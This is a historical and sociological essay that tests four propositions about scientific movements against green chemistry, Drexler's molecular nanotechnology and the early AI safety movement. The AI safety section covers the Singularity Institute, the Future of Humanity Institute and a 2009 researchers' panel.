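In the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, Congress made it national policy to prevent pollution at its source whenever feasible, with recycling, treatment and disposal as the next options, in that order. Maxim links this change to repeated controversies over toxic chemicals and to the crisis of legitimacy the EPA faced because its existing rules had not controlled them. In a manual for the new programme, EPA staff faulted chemists for generally giving "little or no consideration" to the toxicity of the substances they designed.

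Companies and universities had little financial reason to look for alternatives, according to Distillations, so the government paid them to. In 1991 the EPA began a small research programme called "Alternative Synthetic Pathways for Pollution Prevention". The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American chemistry, followed in 1992 with a $950,000 call for projects. In 1993 the EPA widened its programme to include solvents and safer products and renamed it "Green Chemistry". Anastas, who joined the agency in 1989, had coined that term by 1991.

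Other institutions soon followed. The Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge began in 1995 and gave awards to companies and academics. In 1997 the EPA, the University of North Carolina and several companies created the Green Chemistry Institute, which the American Chemical Society took over in the early 2000s. Anastas and Warner published the principles in *Green Chemistry: Theory and Practice* in 1998, and the journal *Green Chemistry* started in Britain a year later with support from the Royal Society of Chemistry. The EPA stressed that its partnerships were "completely voluntary", and its partners came to include Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and the American Petroleum Institute.

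### Maxim's test of the four propositions

Between June 2013 and June 2014, Maxim interviewed 34 American and 36 French researchers who said they worked in green chemistry. She found them through web and literature searches, a list of projects funded by the French National Research Agency, and other chemists' suggestions. Nearly all worked in universities or public research centres. She compared the interviews and the field's documented history with each of Frickel and Gross's propositions. Since everyone in the sample had adopted the label, the interviews are better evidence of what the label meant to them than of why other chemists did not adopt it.

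According to Proposition 1, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status insiders have a complaint. Maxim's main finding is that the impulse for green chemistry in the United States came from policy. Anastas was young and had no great academic standing, but he had charisma, a capacity for hard work and the political legitimacy of the EPA. Well-placed chemists soon joined, above all Kenneth Hancock, who directed the NSF's chemistry division. Hancock said that every man-made environmental problem "comes from chemistry", and that any solution would come from chemistry too.

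The French movement began later and higher in the scientific hierarchy. The national agricultural research institute, INRA, was the first to invest in it, in the early 2000s. In 2006 Isabelle Rico-Lattes, a prize-winning chemist at the national research centre CNRS, started a programme that grew into a network of about 900 researchers. Government also played a large part in France, through research funding, but the discontent was different, because French chemists worried about the bad public image of their science.

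Maxim thinks proposition 1 fits both the United States and France. Roberts (2005), in *Creating Green Chemistry*, a dissertation on the American movement, found that the same proposition "clearly stands neglected", because a regulator started the programme and its leaders did not come from especially prominent institutions. The two largely agree on the facts, but Maxim emphasises how radical the original aims were and Hancock's early support, while Roberts looks at who started the programme. If status has to mean standing among chemists, Roberts is right about the United States, and the proposition fits France better. The American case also suggests why a movement can sometimes manage without senior founders. Anastas's job didn't depend on a chemistry department, so he probably needed the protection of seniority less.

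The evidence strongly supports Proposition 2, on resources. American interviewees said that funding, mostly public, had been critical to the direction of their work. In France, the National Research Agency's programmes in sustainable chemistry were worth about €9 million a year. Almost all the French interviewees also had industrial partners, which the agency encouraged, and contracts with industry paid for 28 per cent of their teams' operating budgets on average. Universities helped less. Most of the Americans' universities were indifferent, and one chemist described the pressure there as "Publish and get funded", whatever the field.

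American university departments did little of the recruiting, which differs from what proposition 3 would suggest. Most American green chemists were isolated in their departments. "I try to bring GC into the department, but it is difficult to sell," one said. Berkeley, Oregon, Yale and Massachusetts were partial exceptions. Conferences mattered more for recruitment, and one chemist was "immediately converted" after meeting Anastas and Warner at one. Many also said their book brought them into the movement, so reading played a larger role than the theory would predict. French green chemists usually belonged to whole teams of three to several dozen people.

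Maxim found that proposition 4 fit green chemistry worst. Most interviewees had no shared intellectual identity that set them apart from other chemists. They used the term "green chemistry" to manage their funding, teaching and image, and only a small minority spoke mainly of ethical conviction. Many had worked on catalysts or plant-based materials for years before anyone called such work green. The one really new line of research, designing molecules to be harmless, hardly came up.

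The meaning of the label also changed with the funder. In the United States it first meant preventing toxic waste. INRA, which needed work for its crop specialists, made it a synonym for plant-based chemistry, and the first French reference book with the term in its title, in 2005, didn't mention the twelve principles. The CNRS programme then widened the meaning again. A French chemist told Maxim that people used the term "at the whim of tenders", and an American said its meaning "depends on the audience." This complicates proposition 2, because a funder who pays for work under a name will get more work under that name, but some of it will be work that chemists were doing anyway.

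### Three reasons to go green

In *If Chemists Don't Do It, Who's Going To?* (2016), Howard-Grenville, Nelson and colleagues looked more closely at persuasion. They interviewed 38 chemists, some more than once, in three rounds between 2009 and 2015. The first two rounds focused on advocates and adopters, and the last, with ten people, focused on sceptics and chemists who avoided the label. The researchers also attended conferences and workshops, analysed 84 editorials and commentaries, and built a database of 6,394 research papers published from 1990 to 2008.

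They found that advocates always presented the same twelve principles but gave three different reasons for using them. Howard-Grenville and colleagues call these reasons frames, and each appealed to chemists in a particular role:

- The **normalizing** frame presents green chemistry as good chemistry, full of the usual challenges of discovery and design. It appealed to chemists as innovators. One advocate gave academic audiences two minutes on "how bad things are" and 58 on the brilliance of the science.
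- The **moralizing** frame presents it as a duty, because chemists are the people who can make their products less harmful. It appealed to them as teachers and as spokespeople for their subject, and it went down particularly well with students.
- The **pragmatizing** frame presents it as the answer to a practical problem. It appealed to chemists who had such problems. A teaching laboratory that needs fewer fume hoods has room for more students, and a factory that makes less waste pays less to get rid of it.

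One advocate compared the strategy to "intellectual flypaper". The same person could respond to different frames at different times, so the frames appealed to roles more than to types of chemist. But the frames also conflicted. Innovators suspected that a subject so useful for teaching on a small budget could not be first-rate science. People attracted by the savings didn't want to be told to make all their work green. A PVC manufacturer might be glad to reduce factory waste, but would hardly welcome being told that PVC itself was the problem.

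Moral appeals caused the most trouble because they implied a judgement on everyone else. Some chemists felt that if their work wasn't green it must be "red", and an advocate admitted that this made many people's work unacceptable. Some very skilled chemists sympathised with the aim but knew how hard it was to achieve, since a safer solvent may need more energy and a durable material may not break down after use. These chemists recoiled when people they saw as zealots called them irresponsible. The moral appeals also seemed to threaten chemists' view of themselves as objective. Using the label could invite harsher criticism too. One chemist said that colleagues who would otherwise praise a new result began listing its environmental faults as soon as it was connected with green chemistry.

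This is good evidence that advocates do what proposition 4 describes. It's weaker evidence that the frames caused the growth, because much of it is advocates' memories of what worked, and the study doesn't compare chemists who heard different frames.

Howard-Grenville and colleagues also describe green chemistry as a change that chemists made among themselves without an external trigger, which seems to contradict Maxim. They argue that if wider social change had been the immediate cause, the field should have appeared in the 1970s, with the environmental movement and the first big environmental laws. But this doesn't rule out the 1990 Act as a trigger, since it came just before the EPA's first grants. Still, no regulator forced chemists to join. Both accounts can be right if the government started and paid for the movement and chemists then did most of the persuading.

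### Counting papers

The movement did very well by several measures. Ten years after the principles appeared, Howard-Grenville and colleagues counted nearly 4,800 papers, almost 1,000 industrial innovations and 12,400 patented inventions. Work in green chemistry also won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Some of the same researchers had checked how reliable the label was. In *Obliteration, Symbolic Adoption, and Other Finicky Challenges in Tracking Innovation Diffusion*, Nelson, Earle and colleagues (2012) had two practising green chemists judge whether each of 10,231 papers used at least one of the twelve principles, which was a lenient test. In the early years most papers that passed lacked the label, partly because it was new. But from 2001 a search for "green chemistry" found more papers than the experts accepted, and in the most recent years they judged that about a quarter of the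 labelled papers were not green chemistry.

Nelson and colleagues discuss several reasons why researchers' use of a label may not match their practice. "Symbolic adoption" means claiming a practice without really following it, and "strategic avoidance" means following it without using the name. Both probably happened here, though we can't infer an author's motives from counts of papers. The counts do support proposition 2 on timing. The whole field had fewer than fifteen papers in 1993, two years after the first EPA grants, so the funding came before the growth.

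### The sceptics

Woodhouse and Breyman (2005) asked whether scientists doing their ordinary jobs could count as participants in a social movement. They described green chemists as a small minority who were gradually institutionalizing their efforts. In a passage that Roberts quotes, they suggested there may be "no substitute for enrolling insiders" if industry is to become environmentally responsible.

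Roberts was less hopeful and concluded that as a scientific movement green chemistry "simply is not working". Many people did research under the name, but few made the changes that its philosophy called for. Conferences were well attended, but most people came only once. Dedicated federal money was scarce, so green chemists depended on existing funders and on industry. Roberts thought this dependence had changed the message from preventing pollution to saving money, and then to "sustainability" as companies used the word. At a 2005 meeting, a manager from a major company said, "We're not going to do green chemistry because we're good guys."

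Roberts's clearest example was a dispute over chlorine. In the 1990s some scientists and policymakers wanted the chemical industry to phase out chlorine, and at a 2005 conference a speaker criticised green chemists for not supporting them. Anastas suggested that the movement's leaders had stayed out on purpose, because they were concerned with properties such as acute toxicity rather than whole classes of chemicals. That is consistent with the principles of green chemistry, since chlorinated compounds are not all equally dangerous. Roberts saw their absence as a lack of political will to oppose any part of the industry. It is unclear from this episode which motive was stronger, but a movement with chemical companies among its partners had good reason to prefer the position that offended fewer of them.

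By 2017 green chemists were still a minority. James Clark, a British pioneer of the field, said in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Greener chemistry* (2017) that only a very small number of academics had taken it seriously at first and that the number was by then "somewhat bigger".

The most serious doubt is about the work of the chemists who did join. The founders had wanted every chemist to be trained in toxicology, but Maxim found in her 70 interviews that most green chemists had nothing to do with it. Only seven of the 36 French chemists, and few of the Americans, had ever worked with toxicologists or with ecotoxicologists, who study effects on wildlife and ecosystems. One French chemist who worked with nanoparticles, extremely small particles whose safety was uncertain, admitted that "we haven't thought about their toxicity yet". Ionic liquids, salts that are liquid at fairly low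 temperatures, became popular as green replacements for toxic solvents, although some of them are toxic too.

Many chemists said the danger came from how people used a substance, which chemists could not control. Others thought of toxicology as a service to use after they had made a molecule, whereas the founders had wanted it to guide the design. Toxicologists found routine testing dull, and funders rarely paid for it. The reactivity that makes a molecule useful also often makes it toxic. David Constable, who directed the Green Chemistry Institute, said major research universities were "ferociously antagonistic" to teaching the subject.

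### Acceptance at the price of content

Green chemistry spread most easily where it required the least change. Advocates offered the principles as tools and told chemists that one or two might be enough. A specialist in catalysts could therefore join without changing any experiments, while a chemist who took toxicology seriously had to learn a new subject and find new collaborators. Some of the resistance to green chemistry may have faded because most recruits left out toxicology, the part that clashed most with ordinary chemistry.

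This outcome is defensible. A French chemist told Maxim that replacing one solvent or using fewer natural resources "is always a win", even if the result isn't fully green. Some advocates wanted to keep the definition loose because it let chemists in different jobs and countries find their own uses for it. A stricter movement might not have achieved more, since designing safe molecules is hard under any framing, though not impossible. The few Americans who worked with toxicologists mostly belonged to groups such as those at Berkeley and Oregon, or worked with Anastas, Warner and Terry Collins, another prominent advocate. The label could spread through journals and calls for proposals, but the harder work of designing safe molecules seems to have required personal contact with people who already believed in it, though chemists who already cared about toxicity may have sought these groups out.

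Nobody outside the movement checked the content of green chemistry either. In genetic toxicology, regulators who wanted an Ames test could ask to see the result, but the EPA's green chemistry programme was voluntary, and the American Chemical Society avoided certifying chemists or their work as green. Howard-Grenville and colleagues think that a stronger role for the Society might have suppressed the variety that helped the field grow. Any movement that restates its aims in its audience's terms, as some AI safety researchers later did for machine learning, faces the same trade-off between outside checks and variety.

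Green chemists hoped that their movement would disappear. Several told Roberts that they would have failed if people were still discussing green chemistry in twenty years, because by then all chemistry should be green. But a label can also disappear because it has become too broad to mean anything, so its disappearance alone wouldn't show that the movement had succeeded. A better test is whether chemists now consider toxicity when they design a molecule.

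## Molecular nanotechnology: an outsider's programme displaced by established scientists

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which tiny machines would build products by assembling molecules in chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler began promoting the idea in the 1980s and made "nanotechnology" a familiar word. Twenty years later governments were spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but Drexler's programme got almost none of that money. Unlike the founders of genetic toxicology, who had been leading geneticists, Drexler had no standing among the scientists who would have to do the work, in his case chemists and physicists. He also had no agency behind him, whereas green chemistry had started inside the EPA.

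### Machines that build with molecules

In 1977 Drexler was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinking about what people might one day build in space. He noticed that living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, makes proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order. Drexler reasoned that engineers could eventually design such machines, including machines that build other machines. He published the idea in a scientific journal in 1981 and presented it to the public in a 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*.

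The central device is the assembler, which would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool, move it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, let it bond there, and then fetch the next one. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and meet by chance, so the chemist controls the product by choosing the ingredients and conditions. An assembler would also control where the molecules meet.

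Drexler expected such machines to be extremely productive. If a part moves at speed $v$ over a distance $L$, the number of times it can repeat the movement each second is roughly

$$f \approx \frac{v}{L}$$

If a machine is a million times smaller and its parts move at the same speed, it works a million times as fast and makes a million times as much for its weight. A single assembler would still be far too small to make anything visible, so in the book assemblers first copy themselves. After $n$ rounds of copying, one assembler becomes $2^n$, so sixty rounds produce about a billion billion.

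By the same arithmetic, self-replicating devices that escaped control and could use ordinary matter as raw material might consume everything alive and leave only "grey goo". Drexler also predicted material abundance, the repair of ageing cells and the settlement of space. He thought the technology was inevitable and wanted society to prepare for it. The founders of AI safety later combined promise and warning in the same way.

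### An audience outside chemistry

In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, to tell people about the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces what happened next, using 16 interviews, the institute's newsletters, congressional hearings, news items in *Science* and 327 stories in the general press. Until the early 1990s the press mostly repeated Drexler's version of nanotechnology, often in reviews of science fiction. The few scientists who had heard of it thought it was science fiction.

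Foresight did gain some respectability. In 1992 Drexler testified at a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore, then a senator, and presented molecular manufacturing as a cure for pollution. The institute's conferences grew from an invitation-only meeting in 1989 to one with more than 500 people in 2001. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, gave keynote talks in 1995 and 1997. In 1996 he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, carbon molecules shaped like cages.

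Drexler was an outsider despite his doctorate from MIT. The physicist Richard Jones, who took part in the later debates, writes in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011) that Drexler had "not been socialised into any of the relevant scientific communities". Many of his admirers were computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs. People also associated him with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which probably hurt his standing with chemists.

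### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The word "nanotechnology" also had a less ambitious meaning. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining, and in 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for work at sizes from 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This definition depended only on size, so it covered work that many chemists, physicists and materials scientists were already doing.

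In the late 1990s established scientists had a good reason to adopt the name "nanotechnology". Congress was moving to double the budget for biomedical research, while money for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences again. On 21 January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in a speech at the California Institute of Technology. He put its value at $500 million (White House, 2000), but that figure included existing work. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) gives the request for 2001 as $497 million, an increase of $227 million on the $270 million a year that agencies were already spending. About 70 per cent of the increase was for university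 research.

Clinton's speech credited the idea to the physicist Richard Feynman, who gave a talk in 1959 about arranging atoms one by one. Drexler had come across the largely forgotten talk in 1979 and presented it as the origin of his own programme, and the government was now using the same origin story but leaving him out.

Scientists had borrowed some of his language too. Smalley told Congress in 1999 that a "golden new era" was coming. But once the field had funding, the visions became a liability. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a deadly swarm of nanomachines, followed in 2002. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and researchers worried that the public would turn against nanotechnology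 next. One biophysicist told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

### Drexler against Smalley

In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the available space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay there.

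Drexler replied in an open letter, which became the first of four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the exchange, which went like this:

1. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. Assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose own bonds would keep most of their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes manage without fingers, so assemblers could too.
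2. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme can do precise chemistry, but the enzymes we know need water. They can't make anything that is unstable in water, and living things don't make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler had enzyme-like tools that worked without water, this was a whole new chemistry, and Smalley asked him to explain it.
3. Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes. It was a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices. Holding the molecules in position would keep them away from unwanted partners and so prevent most side reactions. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* had calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second with very few errors. If one reaction gave the wrong product, the designer should choose another.
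4. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but not the one you want. Many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably would be anything but very short.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's last objection is much stronger, because a general-purpose factory needs many reliable reactions and Drexler had calculations but no demonstration. But Smalley was wrong to say that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy amounted to admitting that the idea could not work.

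Both men were also concerned about funding. Smalley was the initiative's best-known scientific advocate, and Drexler accused him of denying the danger to protect its funding. Drexler wanted an independent review and a coordinated engineering programme, and wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be like unilateral disarmament. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children", citing essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom were afraid of self-replicating robots.

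Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that publications like this magazine recruited the two men to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into a quarrel between two opposed positions. That format leaves little room for the view that a modest amount of mechanosynthesis might work.

### A study of something else

In the same month, December 2003, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* gave the initiative a permanent legal basis and authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final Act called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, in which molecules form structures without a machine to place them. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, an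 industry representative, as saying that scientists and Congress had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The Act still ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, a danger Drexler had raised.

The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians had always thought they were funding his vision. Senators did speak of building things atom by atom, but they may have been repeating a slogan.

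The committee that did the study took up the bigger question anyway. National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found self-assembly feasible for materials and for simple devices. Complex products are harder because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each of $n$ joins goes wrong with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the share of perfect products is

$$Y = (1-p)^n$$

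If one join in 10,000 fails, a structure with 1,000 joins comes out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 joins does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Manufacturing systems like Drexler's would therefore need extremely low error rates or good error correction, along with high speed and efficiency. The committee did not call them impossible. Researchers had already used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms, to carry out each step of a simple organic reaction. But the committee found no experiments that could support predictions about a whole system's reliability, and it recommended doing some. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called this "quite good" by Washington's standards.

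### The four propositions

By the early 1990s Drexler had a programme, an organisation and sceptics, so a movement existed, and no leading chemist had started it. That counts against proposition 1, which links the start of a movement to complaints from high-status intellectuals. Drexler's later defeat doesn't support the proposition, because the proposition is about how movements start. The defeat does fit the mechanism behind it, since Smalley could promise a golden era and remain a respected chemist, while Drexler's promises made chemists trust him less.

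How much of the demand for nanotechnology did Drexler create? Granqvist and Laurila think that he and the novelists made the public and the government receptive to it, and Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in the field. Jones is wary of the popular story in which ordinary scientists stole a visionary's word. The various branches of nanoscale research were well developed before the word became fashionable, a British government programme had begun in 1988, and officials and businesses were looking for the next big technology. My reading of this evidence would be

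 that Drexler did more for the name and the excitement than for the existence of the funding. Physicists and chemists would probably have asked for money under some other heading.

These established scientists fit proposition 1 well, since they had senior leaders and a grievance about biomedical funding. They fit Frickel and Gross's definition of a movement less well, because it requires resistance from colleagues, and few colleagues had a reason to resist. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option".

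Proposition 2, on resources, holds for Drexler's programme in that it had few resources and did badly. Foresight offered a $250,000 prize and its sister institute gave small grants, but neither the institute nor its allies got federal money. The theory is less useful for explaining how that money affected them. Large sums for work called "nanotechnology" gave better-placed people a reason to claim the word, and then a reason to keep Drexler out. *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, a study of five groups involved in nanotechnology between 1986 and 2005, similarly concludes that the strategies that won broad support for molecular manufacturing also helped to replace it with easier goals.

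The case also supports proposition 3, on recruitment. Drexler ran a study group at MIT and a ten-week course at Stanford, but he had no department where students could take a doctorate in the subject and expect a job afterwards. Smalley had a nanotechnology programme across six departments at Rice. Famous speakers lent Foresight credibility by appearing at its conferences, but most then went back to their own research.

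On proposition 4, Drexler's framing worked on the public but failed with chemists, who had different concerns. Foresight tried to adapt. Peterson announced in 2004 that it would put more emphasis on benefits, and both she and Drexler played down self-replication. This reframing did little for them because by then other people had the money and the official definition, and futurists had already been absent from the initiative's main workshop on social implications in December 2003.

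### Was the programme simply wrong?

Molecular manufacturing may have failed because it doesn't work, in which case a sociological explanation is unnecessary. George Whitesides, a leading Harvard chemist, called assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle", as Ball reports in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*. A more convincing explanation is that, even if assemblers are possible, the idea gave researchers too little to work on. Jones notes that *Engines of Creation* contained few details on which anyone could base a laboratory programme. A researcher with a three-year grant needs an experiment that can start right away, and fullerenes offered plenty of those.

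The order of events suggests that technical failure doesn't fully explain why Drexler's programme was displaced. The initiative left it out in 2000, before Smalley's article and six years before the National Research Council's review, so nobody had tested the idea and found that it failed. Drexler said *Nanosystems* had survived a decade of scrutiny, while Jones thinks scientists had mostly not examined its details. Chemists may still have judged correctly from experience. The lack of assemblers in the following years is weak evidence, because, as Ball also wrote, no one was seriously trying to build them. Movement theory doesn't consider whether ideas are correct, so in this case it leaves out a plausible cause of the outcome.

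Whatever the cause, the nanotechnology label and its funding outlived Drexler's programme. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* requests $1.45 billion and puts total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion. Nanotechnologists dropped both Drexler and his central idea, whereas green chemists had kept their founders and diluted the content. The budget for nanotechnology is therefore a misleading measure of how well Drexler's movement succeeded.

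## The Singularity Institute and the outsiders who founded AI safety, 2000 to 2013

The worry that intelligent machines might escape human control is about as old as the computer, and some eminent scientists were among the first to voice it. Yet no lasting group organised around it until the early 2000s, and its founders had no standing in AI research. AI safety is therefore a hard case for proposition 1, under which a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status insiders have a complaint.

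### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, who had laid much of the foundation of computer science, gave a talk in 1951 called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He said that once machines could think, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The talk did not appear in print during his lifetime.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a more practical argument in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine may act too fast for people to step in once it has started, and that it will follow its instructions even if they differ from what people want. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. Samuel argued that a machine has no will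 of its own and does only what people have programmed it to do.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 article. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. A simple model shows why this might go quickly. Suppose the first redesign takes a time $t$, each new machine thinks $k$ times as fast as the last, and every redesign needs the same amount of thinking. However many redesigns there are, the total time stays below

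$$T = t + \frac{t}{k} + \frac{t}{k^2} + \dots = \frac{tk}{k-1}$$

If $t$ is two years and speed doubles each time, the whole series of redesigns takes four years. The weak point is the assumption that each redesign needs the same amount of thinking. If each needs twice as much as the one before, every redesign takes two years and there is no explosion.

None of the three men set up a research programme on controlling machines, raised money for one or recruited students to it. Good even wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. Turing and Good had a prediction more than a grievance, and a prediction alone doesn't put anyone in conflict with colleagues. Wiener did have a grievance, but he had little influence over AI researchers. John McCarthy, who named their field, later said he chose the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics.

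There was also very little for a follower to do. When Lederberg began to worry about chemical mutagens in 1950, he could test them on bacteria in his own laboratory. No computer of 1965 could do anything like what Good described, so a student who took the warning seriously had no experiment to run. Eminent scientists' complaints about mutagens produced no movement for eighteen years because the geneticists lacked organisation. The people who gave early warnings about AI lacked organisation too, but they also lacked a workable research problem, a factor missing from proposition 1.

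### A founder without credentials

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty and had never been to university when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an old encyclopedia article, calls him "mostly self-educated" and mentions his involvement with the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death.

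The Institute originally aimed to make advanced AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) defines the Singularity as the technological creation of an intelligence smarter than a human. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve itself and would eventually be able to "decide what to do next". In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a programming language designed with seed AI in mind, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article.

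Accounts differ on when the aim changed. The Institute's successor, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put the Institute's turn towards countering the risks in 2005. An announcement from April 2001, when the Institute had just obtained charitable status (Yudkowsky 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*), helps to settle this. In a longer notice on the Foresight Institute's website, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was still to build the first "transhuman" AI. But the Institute was already studying "Friendly AI", meaning goal systems that would make an AI benevolent, and had begun to "evangelize" it to other AI projects.

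So the worry about safety began before 2005, though that may be a fair date for when safety became the Institute's main purpose. In 2001 the Institute planned to be the first to build AI and to build it safely, and for a while Yudkowsky evidently saw no conflict between these goals.

The date matters because a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense needs a programme, an organised group and some resistance. The Institute had a group from 2000 and a safety programme within about three years. Resistance is harder to date, since most AI researchers had probably never heard of the Institute. By 2009, as the next few pages show, leading researchers had considered and rejected its central worry. The movement therefore emerged sometime between 2001 and 2009, and no leading machine learning researcher started it.

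Its founder's age fits the theory poorly in another way. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the 2005 article, Frickel and Gross expected older intellectuals to lead the scientific movements most closely tied to wider social movements, because older people can better withstand the risks of political involvement. The Singularity Institute grew directly out of the transhumanist movement, yet its leader was barely an adult.

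### The first patrons

The Atkinses gave the Institute its first money, and other transhumanists and futurists donated later. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its lead donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, among its largest donors.

The Institute's budget was small. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), a staff member said the Institute spent about $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, and Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000. Some visiting fellows received only room and board. People on LessWrong later disputed the interview, so these figures are approximate, but the scale is clear enough. By comparison, the National Science Foundation's first call for green chemistry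 projects, in 1992, was worth nearly twice the Institute's annual budget.

Because the Institute was privately funded, it had to convince only a few donors, not referees or grant panels. This funding also made useful introductions possible. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Although the Institute had almost no standing among AI researchers, it helped to finance a company that later employed many of them.

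Other potential donors were more doubtful. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), named after the Institute's annual conference, calls it regrettable that many people "laugh off" the subject, but does not rate the Institute as a strong giving opportunity. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique on LessWrong that counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the Institute. Low status could therefore cost the Institute money as well as acceptance, even though its funding came from outside academia.

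### A philosopher at Oxford

The movement's other early base was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Campos and Schiff date its founding to 2003, but 2005 is correct. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, gave its dates as 2005–2024 in the title of its final report. The institute studied existential risks, meaning anything that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and AI was one of several.

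Bostrom and the Singularity Institute came from the same circle. He co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998 and talked with members of the Singularity Institute on mailing lists for more than a decade. Campos and Schiff say his 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew largely on ideas from members of the two institutes.

Bostrom only partly fits the description of a high-status insider in proposition 1. He had a doctorate, academic publications and a post at one of the world's most prestigious universities. But he was in his early thirties in 2005 and not yet eminent, and his standing was in philosophy, so he could not protect a young computer scientist who took up the subject. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of either institute's members had a background in technical AI research.

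Bostrom wanted AI researchers to work differently, and he was an outsider among them. One could argue that human extinction belongs to no single field and that a philosopher is as much an insider on it as anyone. His case would then fit proposition 1, but only by replacing AI research, the field the movement is supposed to be changing, with the study of extinction.

Oxford still gave Bostrom much that the Singularity Institute lacked. He could hire researchers into university posts and put arguments from the mailing lists into academic form, and journalists and officials recognised the university's name. It seems that Oxford's status got him a public hearing but didn't make the subject a safe choice for a doctoral student in machine learning.

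### The AI researchers' panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research. He commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng from machine learning. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

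After some months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison between the two meetings. The biologists had faced rapid developments and had recently paused their own research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers were often disappointed by the pace.

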